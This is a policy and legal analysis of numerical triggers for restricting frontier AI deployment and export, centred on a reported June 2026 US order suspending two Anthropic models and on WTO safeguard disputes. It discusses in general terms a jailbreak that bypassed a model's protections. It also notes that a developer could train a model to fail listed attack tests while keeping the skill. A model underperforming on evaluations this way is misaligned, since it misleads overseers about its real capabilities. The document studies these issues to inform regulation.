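# Drafting quantitative triggers for restrictions on frontier AI deployment and export

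## The parts of a trigger and where discretion enters

A quantitative trigger is a condition in a legal rule that allows or imposes a restriction once a measurable quantity reaches a stated number. Such conditions are common outside AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, gives the example of a US limit of 100 parts per million on lead in children's products. Governments have begun to write similar conditions for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones.

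A trigger without a number usually relies on a phrase such as "unacceptable risk", which gives officials discretion to restrict a model or leave it alone on the same facts. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department went further and restricted two Anthropic models by letter, with no published criterion. A number reduces this discretion, but by less than it seems to, because someone must still choose what to measure, measure it and act on the result.

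### Deployment and export

A deployment restriction limits a developer's ability to offer a model to users, wherever they are. An export restriction limits supply to foreign places or foreign people. "Export" is harder to define because the law was developed for goods, software and technical documents that cross a border, and a foreign user can access a model without any of these leaving the country.

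At its simplest, exporting a model means sending abroad its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that determine the model's outputs. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, introduced a licence requirement for the weights of models above a certain amount of training computation, exempting published weights, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains. BIS removed that control in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

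Export can also mean hosted access, in which a user abroad sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the leading US companies sell their models' capabilities worldwide this way while keeping the weights in the United States. A control on weights alone would therefore miss most foreign use of those models. The June 2026 order treated access to a model as an export, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as a novel reading of the law.

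The third sense is the "deemed export", in which a company gives a foreign national access inside the country. The June order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and the company responded by disabling both models for all customers (National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In practice, the export restriction became a deployment restriction. A drafter who writes "export" without choosing among these senses lets the official decide much of the rule's scope before any number is applied.

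### The quantities

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule under which those who exceed a set value of some quantity face more scrutiny than the rest. The quantity is the metric, and three kinds of metric recur in rules on AI.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

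Total processing performance (TPP) measures the speed of a chip rather than the size of a training run. It equals the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as completing a simulated network attack. During the test, the model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The result is usually the share of tasks the model completes.

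In comparing these metrics, Bommasani and colleagues emphasize when each can be measured, how much agreement there is on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check the figure. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model only once it exists and measure its actual use only after release. A condition for first release therefore cannot depend on the number of users. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, compares the metrics by how closely they relate to harm. Risk, expressed as a probability and a severity, has the most direct link to harm but is the hardest to estimate. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor proxy. Capabilities fall between the two, which may be why developers' own safety frameworks use them most.

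### A simple rule taken apart

Consider an invented rule:

> A developer may not offer the public a model that completes 40% or more of the tasks in the National Network Attack Test, which the Agency administers. The Agency may exempt a model if the public interest requires it. The restriction ends when the Agency is satisfied that the developer has addressed the risk.

This invented rule has a metric (the share of tasks completed), a threshold (40%), a decision-maker (the Agency), a consequence (no public offer), an exception and a condition for lifting the restriction. It also needs a measurement protocol, a written procedure that sets out who measures the metric, on what, how and when. The rule includes almost none of these details, which gives the Agency much of its discretion.

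The metric is a score that depends on the list of tasks, so an Agency that may revise the list can move every model's score without changing the 40% threshold. The score also depends on what "the model" means. Developers usually surround a model with filters, refusals and monitoring, here called model protections. A model might refuse nearly every task in the test with these protections on but complete most of them with the protections off, and both scores would be accurate.

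Discretion can enter even through the threshold, which seems the firmest part of the rule. Suppose a model completes 17, 19 and 21 of a test's 50 tasks in three runs, scoring 34%, 38% and 42%. The average is below the threshold and the best run is above it. If the Agency chooses between the average and the best run after seeing the scores, it is choosing whether the rule is triggered.

The number of attempts allowed per task can matter even more. A model with a 5% chance of completing any given task on each attempt has an expected score of 5% if it gets one attempt per task. If the Agency allows ten independent attempts and counts a task as complete when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The text of the rule permits either procedure, so the same model could look harmless or come close to the threshold for a ban, depending on which one the Agency chooses.

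The rule makes the Agency responsible for the test but does not require it to test every model, or to test by any particular date. An Agency that chooses which models to test has considerable influence over which models it restricts. Leaving the measurement to developers creates a different problem. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York to warn that when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it does not.

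The consequence is also ambiguous, since "the public" may or may not include 500 selected business customers. The exception lets the Agency override the threshold and leave a model unrestricted, and "public interest" hardly limits that power. The last sentence of the rule is even looser, because only the Agency's judgement can lift a restriction that was triggered by a number. A firmer version might lift the restriction when the model scores below 40% on a retest under the same protocol, or after a fixed period unless the Agency repeats the finding.

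The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 sets a precise threshold but leaves BIS discretion on both sides of it. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS can still require a licence below the threshold by notifying a company that specified items present an "unacceptable risk" of reaching the restricted use, and above the threshold it decides licence applications case by case. Data centres that already supply "significant" computing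 power to these companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS did not specifically define "significant", though it seems to have had the same 12,000,000 in mind.

The number sets the default here. This is useful to an exporter well under the threshold with no letter from BIS, who can plan on not needing a licence under this provision, but the assurance is weaker than a reader would infer from the figure alone.

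### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call the choice between the number and the phrase a choice between a rule and a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. A rule has its content before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour. A court or an official gives content to a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, when applying it afterwards to what somebody did.

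Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules generally cost more to create because the lawmaker must settle the hard questions in advance, but they cost less to use, both for people who want to know what they may do and for the official who later judges them. If F is the extra cost of writing a rule, s the saving each time somebody needs to work out what the law requires, and n the number of such occasions, the rule is cheaper when n × s exceeds F. Here n includes every developer who plans a release and every customer who considers building a product on a frontier model, as well as every official decision. A rule may therefore be cheaper even though few companies build frontier models and officials will make few decisions. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them.

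A rule fits some cases poorly. Under the 40% rule, a model that completes only the easy half of the test is restricted, while one that completes only the most dangerous third is not. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive when it catches harmless cases and underinclusive when it misses harmful ones. An official applying a standard could treat both models correctly if the official understood them, but the developers would learn the decision late.

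Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how finely a law separates kinds of behaviour from when that detail is settled, so a precise law is not necessarily a rule. If the Agency settles the number of attempts after the test, the invented rule is in that respect a standard, even though its trigger is a numerical percentage.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make a serious case for beginning AI regulation with standards. They place high-level principles and specific rules on a spectrum, and recommend that policymakers start mostly with principles, under close oversight, and probably move towards rules over time. They argue that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that regulators lack expertise and information, and that detailed rules can become outdated or encourage box-ticking. They also assume that frontier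 developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong. They mainly discuss the safety measures that a developer must adopt. The argument for discretion is weaker when a model already in use may be withdrawn, because the uncertainty then also falls on customers, who may be much less able to absorb it.

### Four jobs for a threshold

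A threshold can bring a developer into the scope of a law, for instance by requiring it to report a training run. It can also open an investigation, as percentage thresholds for import volumes and prices do in the EU's clause on farm imports from Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. A presumptive trigger makes an investigation or a restriction the default, subject to contrary evidence. For example, a restriction might apply unless the developer produces evidence against it. An automatic trigger imposes a restriction without any further decision.

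The November 2026 chip rule contains a related presumption. If a foreign data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knows of the prohibited use, as Holland & Knight explain.

A measurement can be accurate enough to trigger a reporting duty but too crude to trigger an automatic restriction. Suppose that developers release 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous enough to restrict. A test flags 9 of those 10, along with 9 of the 90 harmless models. Half of the 18 flagged models are false triggers, and one dangerous model is a missed trigger. If the test only determines who must file a report, nine developers do some unnecessary paperwork. If it opens investigations, nine developers lose time and staff to them, though the investigators can still clear the models. If it creates a presumption that a flagged model is dangerous,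 those developers must prove otherwise, perhaps with their products off the market in the meantime. If it restricts models automatically, nine harmless models are restricted, and no later step in the procedure corrects the mistake.

The tolerable rate of false triggers falls from the first job to the last. If the first threshold misses a model, that model is outside the scope of the law and may never reach the more careful tests, so it makes sense to set this threshold low and accept many false triggers there.

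Most expert opinion on training compute fits this reasoning. Bommasani and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both see it as at best an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts and found general agreement that different thresholds should serve different purposes and use different metrics. Respondents were divided on the role of training compute but widely agreed that it should not by itself determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. Some participants doubted that thresholds are a suitable tool, though they were not asked this directly.

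### Goodhart's law

All of this assumes that the metric remains reliable once a restriction depends on it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. Developers ordinarily want high scores on capability tests, but a trigger gives them a reason to want low ones. A developer could train a model to fail the listed attack tasks without removing the underlying skill, which would lower the score but leave the danger unchanged.

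Training compute is open to similar pressure. A developer can stop just short of the threshold, or spend less compute on training and more on generating each answer. It can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one and, as Bommasani and colleagues note, makes training compute difficult to account for. Developers also have commercial reasons to do these things, so a figure below the threshold is not necessarily a sign of evasion.

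A drafter can respond by widening the definition of the metric. An operator can avoid a limit on computing power per data centre by dividing the work among several sites, so the November 2026 rule adds together the power of "linked data centers". WilmerHale describes these as separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". This closes the gap, but someone must now judge whether two sites that share some of their work are a unified whole.

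## A restriction with no published criterion: the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline for 18 days. It published neither the finding that led it to act nor the condition that would let the models return. The public knows about the order mostly from press reports of the department's letters and from Anthropic's account. Hoefer warns in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that much of this information is second-hand and comes from parties with a stake in how others see the dispute.

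### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different protections, as Thubron explains in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Fable 5 was the public version. A user who got past its protections might therefore gain access to Mythos 5 abilities that Fable 5 is supposed to withhold.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality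 in real time.

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to exporters of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, and often follows them with public restrictions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, by the former State Department legal adviser Brian Egan, describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

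BIS sent Nvidia an earlier letter in April 2025 that required a licence "for the indefinite future" to sell its H20 chip to China. The company took a $5.5 billion charge. As National Law Review notes, the only public record of the requirement was Nvidia's securities filing, and sales resumed that July without any public document. That letter covered one product and one country, while Anthropic's covered every foreign person in the world.

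News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, quotes some of the letter's terms. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so licences granted one by one could hardly have kept the service running.

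Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials the following Monday. The government wanted assurances that the models could not be used to harm the United States, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. No developer of a general-purpose model could give such an assurance if it were taken literally.

In another letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. (Mondaq places this letter one week after the first, but the dates it gives are two weeks apart.) He left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. His reason for the exemption, as quoted by Reddie, was that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". The quoted passage does not identify the safeguards or explain how he judged them.

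Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Fable's return and fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Anthropic had by then added protections against the weakness that had prompted the controls. It also quotes Lutnick's praise for "significant progress" in the talks and mentions Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. Another developer in the same position could copy a technical fix if it knew what the fix was, but could not know how much progress in negotiations would be enough. Anthropic announced that access to both models had been restored, though National Law Review wrote later in July that Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US institutions.

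### Two legal grounds without a number

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mondaq. Under section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), Commerce may place interim controls on a technology if it is "emerging or foundational" and national security depends on it. The second provision, section 744.22(b), belongs to BIS's own Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and lets BIS require a licence for specific exports that pose an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military-intelligence uses or users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

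Neither ground includes a measurable condition for imposing a control. A developer reading both provisions on 8 June could not have worked out whether Fable 5 would need a licence.

The control also had no defined end. The word "interim" does not set a date, and an official's finding that a risk is unacceptable stands until an official changes it.

The Bloomberg report says Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. A Reuters report, carried by iTnews as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, says he warned of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. These accounts are compatible if the letter repeated the legal test without giving the facts that met it.

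Lawyers also questioned whether the provisions extended this far. Mondaq cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which the industry relies, that do not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked it. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but Lutnick used it to impose a worldwide requirement. Mondaq accepts, however, that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

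The January 2025 control on model weights would not have settled the case, because the dispute was about hosted access. Commerce had also announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that control, though the text stayed in the regulations (National Law Review).

On 18 June, members of Congress asked Commerce for the factual basis of the finding and for its technical evaluation (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they read section 4817 as requiring. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). If he is right, Commerce could impose the control without a numerical threshold or a review by other agencies.

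### The disputed finding

The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its protections should prevent. Researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to obtain information about software weaknesses, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concern with senior officials.

Accounts differ on how serious this was. Mondaq, summarizing public reports, describes a bypass that opened up the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities, including finding previously unknown flaws and writing working attack code. Anthropic says that the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Hoefer mentions a security researcher who saw the work and considered it defensive research rather than a jailbreak.

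Anthropic's defence relies on a distinction between narrow jailbreaks, which unlock some prohibited help in particular circumstances, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of it. Anthropic says that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), together spent thousands of hours on Fable's protections before release without finding a universal jailbreak. It concedes that someone will probably find one eventually. It argues that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would, if applied to everyone, essentially halt new releases across the industry. That conclusion holds if any bypass is enough for a recall. The government may have had a more demanding test in mind, but without a published criterion neither Anthropic nor its critics can check.

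Officials may also have had other reasons. Hoefer cites reporting that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities, though this rests on a single source and Anthropic says nobody raised it with the company. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) repeats a report that an AISI official had spoken of "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak shortly before the order. This is weak evidence, since the article is third-hand and wrongly reports that Fable 5 was back online in mid-June. Still, either foreign access or a nearly complete universal jailbreak would justify urgency better than the demonstration Anthropic describes.

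The government may have withheld its evidence because it came from secret intelligence, but that does not explain why the criterion had to be secret too. A government can publish a rule that confirmed access by a hostile intelligence service triggers a restriction, and show the proof in a given case only to people with security clearance.

### Two theories of when to restrict

Hoefer distinguishes two approaches the government could have been taking. Officials using an incremental-risk approach restrict a model if it materially expands what an adversary can already do with other tools. Officials using a capability-based approach restrict any model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's point about other public models is a strong defence under the first approach but nearly irrelevant under the second.

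Either approach could use a number. As an invented example, suppose Fable 5, with its protections bypassed, completes 45% of a set of attack tasks, and the best model already on the market completes 43%. A capability-based trigger at 40% would restrict both models. An incremental trigger that requires a lead of 10 percentage points would restrict neither.

Under the incremental trigger, if each new model scores 5 points higher than the last, none ever has a 10-point lead, and the best score on the market rises from 43% to 48% to 53% without any restriction. A drafter who chooses this approach would need a fixed baseline, or an upper limit that applies regardless of what competitors offer.

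Hoefer takes the case for the capability-based approach seriously, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and proof that it is new may arrive too late. The approach is also easier to administer, since officials need not track every other model in the world. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so without a threshold the approach could cover almost all of them.

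Hoefer points out that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, already evaluates frontier models before release and has examined what they can do without their protections. In his view, the government still lacks a published standard that links findings to restrictions.

### Acting first and judging later

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for the government. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreign users dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access at once and assess the technical merits later. A developer can mostly recover from a mistaken suspension of a few days, but the harm from leaving a dangerous model available may be irreversible.

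This is a good argument for speed, and for some discretion when a danger appears that no drafter foresaw, but it weakens over time. Officials may have only a warning to go on ninety minutes after receiving it, but they should be able to name the test that a model must pass after two weeks of meetings with the developer's engineers.

A trigger published in advance need not slow officials down. They would have to establish that a model had met the condition, which they ought to do in some form anyway, but they would not need to write a new regulation first.

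Critics with different politics objected to the missing criterion. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticizes the use of export control law with "no published criteria". Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) presents Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when or by what standard to use it.

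The omission also mattered more because the government was already in dispute with Anthropic. In February, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was contesting that in court. Some observers therefore suspected that Commerce had singled it out, and outsiders had no way to tell whether the order was a security decision or retaliation. Egan suggests that Commerce could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat, the steps that would resolve it and whether other models had similar weaknesses.

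### The customer lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a start-up that builds software for drafting court documents, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to the model and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime.

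*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* ended without a ruling on the order. Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the controls, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). The controls lasted 18 days and Legion sued on the eleventh, so the court had a week to rule before the government withdrew them.

Legion might well have lost. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautions against assuming that courts would reject the government's position, since they give the government latitude on national security. A judge would also have struggled to review a finding of "unacceptable risk" on the merits, because the phrase is too vague to check the evidence against easily. With a numerical trigger, a court could at least check whether the agency followed the measurement protocol and whether the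 result reached the threshold.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that calls for a threshold. Its Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and others.

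The order does not specify that threshold or which tests count. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. In effect, a model is covered if its cyber capabilities reach whatever level the NSA Director chooses. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, but agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", so the developer may learn the answer without learning how close the model was to the threshold.

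The formal consequences of coverage are mild. The developer of a covered model can offer the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models.

Critics saw the June letter as a breach of this promise, and R Street calls it the preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed. But section 3(c) limits only what the section itself authorizes, and section 5 preserves departments' authority under other laws, which would include Commerce's export powers. So a developer could follow the voluntary process in full and still receive an is-informed letter. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

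On 26 June, OpenAI limited its next release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch in early July, which suggested that the process would not be entirely voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank opposes the administration on most things, but it concedes that the restriction of Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and judicial review.

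An official said in early August that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the models it covers were among the details still unknown.

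Later coverage gives no sign of a release. In early December, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* set out deadlines for audits and internal controls under a separate voluntary accord that six companies signed in September, but it did not mention the framework.

Some of this secrecy has a sound purpose, because published test tasks would show attackers what the government worries about and let developers train their models to fail those tasks. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process and does not require the framework to be secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the detailed tests classified and adding a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review.

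Mondaq suggests a similar step under export law. Once BIS has identified the technical parameters that worry it, it could publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category in its export list, so that all developers would know which thresholds concern the government.

### What a published trigger would have had to settle

A published trigger for the June case would have needed answers to these questions:

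- Is the metric the model's cyber capability, the ease of bypassing its protections, or evidence of access by a foreign intelligence service? Press reports offer all three as reasons for the order.
- Which configuration counts: Fable 5 as sold, Fable 5 after a successful bypass, or Mythos 5?
- Does the threshold stand alone, or does it depend on what other available models can do? If it stands alone, must the government restrict every model that reaches it?
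- How many prohibited tasks must a bypass unlock, how serious must they be and how reliably must it work?
- Who has to reproduce a finding that comes from another company, and may the developer see the evidence and respond before the restriction begins?
- How quickly must the developer comply, and does the deadline change if it cannot separate foreign users from domestic ones?
- Does the restriction extend to the developer's own foreign employees, who may be the people needed to fix the problem?
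- What qualifies an organization as a "trusted partner", and can one that is not on the list apply?
- Which result on which test lifts the restriction, and when does it expire if nobody runs the test?
- If the evidence is secret, who outside the agency checks that it meets the published condition?

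## What undefined terms have done in trade safeguards and security exceptions

Governments have restricted trade under triggers as loose as "unacceptable risk" since signing the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947. Foreign governments and importers have challenged many of these restrictions, so trade law has a long record of what happens when tribunals apply undefined terms.

### A trigger made of adjectives

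A trade safeguard temporarily restricts imports of a product to protect a domestic industry, as NUS Centre for International Law's *Safeguards* (2016) explains. The foreign exporters need not have done anything unfair. The conditions come from Article XIX of GATT and from the WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, which dates from the founding of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. A government must establish that:

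- imports of the product have increased, absolutely or relative to domestic production;
- the domestic industry has suffered "serious injury" or faces a threat of it;
- the imports caused the injury, leaving aside any harm that came from other causes;
- the increase resulted from "unforeseen developments", a condition that appears only in Article XIX.

None of these conditions includes a number. The agreement defines serious injury as "a significant overall impairment in the position of a domestic industry" but sets no threshold for "significant". A threat of serious injury must be "clearly imminent", and a finding of threat must rest on facts rather than conjecture. The trade remedies chapter of the later trade agreement between Britain and India (UK Government, *UK-India CETA Chapter 4 Trade Remedies*) repeats the definition of serious injury word for word.

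The agreement requires officials to evaluate the rate and amount of the increase in imports, their market share, and changes in sales, production, productivity, capacity utilization, profits and losses, and employment. But it sets no threshold for any of these metrics and no weights for combining them. If sales fall by 10% while employment holds steady, two honest officials could read the text correctly and still disagree about whether the industry has suffered serious injury.

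The drafters were much more precise about the remedy. A provisional safeguard may last up to 200 days, and a full one up to four years, or eight with extensions. A quota may not normally push imports below their average over the last three representative years. After a safeguard ends, the government must usually wait at least two years before it restricts the same product again. Exporting countries may not retaliate during a safeguard's first three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard otherwise conforms to the agreement.

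### Argentina's shoes

In February 1997 Argentina opened an investigation into imported footwear and imposed provisional minimum duties. On the same day it repealed similar duties in place since the end of 1993. It made the new duties definitive in September, and the European Communities (now the EU) brought a complaint to the WTO.

Argentina's figures, as recorded by the WTO panel that heard the complaint, appeared to support its case. Between 1991 and 1995, the import share of the market rose from 12% to 21% by volume, and domestic production fell by an estimated 15%. The European Communities disputed that the industry was shrinking, replying that imports had been falling since 1993 and that production had grown by 7.7% over the period.

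The panel ruled against Argentina in June 1999, and the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels, upheld the result that December. In *Argentina – Safeguard Measures on Imports of Footwear* (1999), the Appellate Body faulted Argentina for comparing imports at the start and end of the period while neglecting the decline in between, and for a finding that was sensitive to the choice of end points. Argentina had reasons for both. It had completed its market reforms in 1991, and it attributed the later decline in imports to the duties it was already charging. If that was right, the duties had lowered the import figures that were supposed to justify protection. A drafter who relies on recorded harm from AI models would face the same difficulty once a restriction had reduced the harm.

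The panel observed that the agreement gives "no numerical guidance" on how large an increase must be, and doubted that it could give any. The Appellate Body set a qualitative test, requiring an increase to be "recent enough, sudden enough, sharp enough, and significant enough" to cause or threaten serious injury. It also rejected a five-year review of trends as too long, because the agreement refers in the present tense to a product that "is being imported".

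This test excludes some cases, such as a slow rise that ended years ago. Beyond that it offers little help, because each "enough" depends on whether the increase can cause serious injury, which has no threshold either. A government planning a safeguard in 2000 knew which four qualities a tribunal would look for, but could not calculate whether its own import figures had them.

Argentina lost on injury for a narrower reason, which was that it had not evaluated two of the listed metrics, capacity utilization and productivity. It said that its file contained the data needed to calculate the first and that its report mentioned the second. The Appellate Body added that officials must assess the industry's overall position, and that an industry may be seriously injured even if some metrics are not declining.

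The ruling also revived the condition about unforeseen developments. The panel had treated a safeguard that satisfied the newer agreement as automatically satisfying Article XIX. The Appellate Body disagreed, so a government could meet every condition in the newer agreement and still lose.

Baracat and Nogues, in the World Bank paper *WTO safeguards and trade liberalization*, argue that the Appellate Body's decisions left countries seriously uncertain about when they could use safeguards. They call it an error to negotiate ambiguous agreements and expect dispute settlement to clarify them. They also find that a later currency devaluation reduced footwear imports more than the earlier protection had. An overvalued currency had worsened the industry's problems, and the safeguards agreement requires officials to separate out alternative causes of this kind.

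### Lamb and steel

In July 1999 the United States put higher tariffs on lamb imports above a set volume, mainly affecting Australia and New Zealand. The US International Trade Commission had found a threat of serious injury to the domestic industry. It had counted farmers who raise live lambs as part of the industry that produces lamb meat. The WTO Appellate Body ruled in May 2001 that this definition of the industry was too broad. It also found that the commission had not demonstrated unforeseen developments or properly separated the harm caused by imports from harm with other causes.

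The ruling clarified "serious" a little by holding that serious injury is a much higher standard than "material" injury, the term used in the rules on dumping (selling exports at unfairly low prices). It ranked the two terms but gave neither a numerical value. The ruling also required panels to examine an agency's explanation critically and consider whether it addressed plausible alternatives. The United States ended the restriction that November, almost 28 months after it began.

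The steel case involved far more trade. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on a range of steel products for a planned three years, and the European Communities and seven other WTO members complained. The WTO appeal report, *US – Steel Safeguards*, examines products individually, including hot-rolled bar and stainless steel rod. Imports of flat-rolled steel had peaked in 1998 and then fallen, and the Appellate Body held that the US International Trade Commission had not adequately explained how they still met the condition of increased imports. The commission had also failed to connect the unforeseen developments it cited, such as the Asian financial crisis, to the increase in imports of each product. Its investigation had counted imports from countries such as Canada and Mexico that the tariffs then exempted.

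In the same ruling, the Appellate Body accepted that imports need not still be rising when officials make their decision, which somewhat weakened the requirement that the increase be "recent". Bush withdrew the tariffs in December 2003, a few weeks after the ruling and under threat of European retaliation. They had been in force for more than 20 months.

Between 1999 and 2003 the Appellate Body decided six appeals over safeguards, and the government defending the safeguard lost every one. So vague terms still constrained governments, but they made the grounds of defeat hard to predict, and rulings came only after the restriction had already had much of its effect. WTO rulings also apply only to future conduct, so a losing government does not have to refund the duties it collected.

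### The security exception in GATT

Article XXI of GATT lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its "essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations". The words "which it considers" appear to let the government decide for itself whether the exception applies. The United States has long argued that they do, and that no panel may review that decision.

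A panel first ruled on the clause in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, in April 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia had, since 2016, restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and other countries. The panel held that a government decides what action is necessary, but that whether there is a war or an emergency in international relations is an objective question for the panel. It defined such an emergency broadly to include armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, and general instability in or around a state.

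Russia won the dispute. The panel readily found an emergency, given the conflict between Russia and Ukraine since 2014. It then asked only whether Russia had identified its security interests in good faith and whether the restrictions were plausibly related to them. The panel required a government to explain the interest at stake more specifically the further a situation is from armed conflict, but even here it set no threshold for how dangerous the situation had to be.

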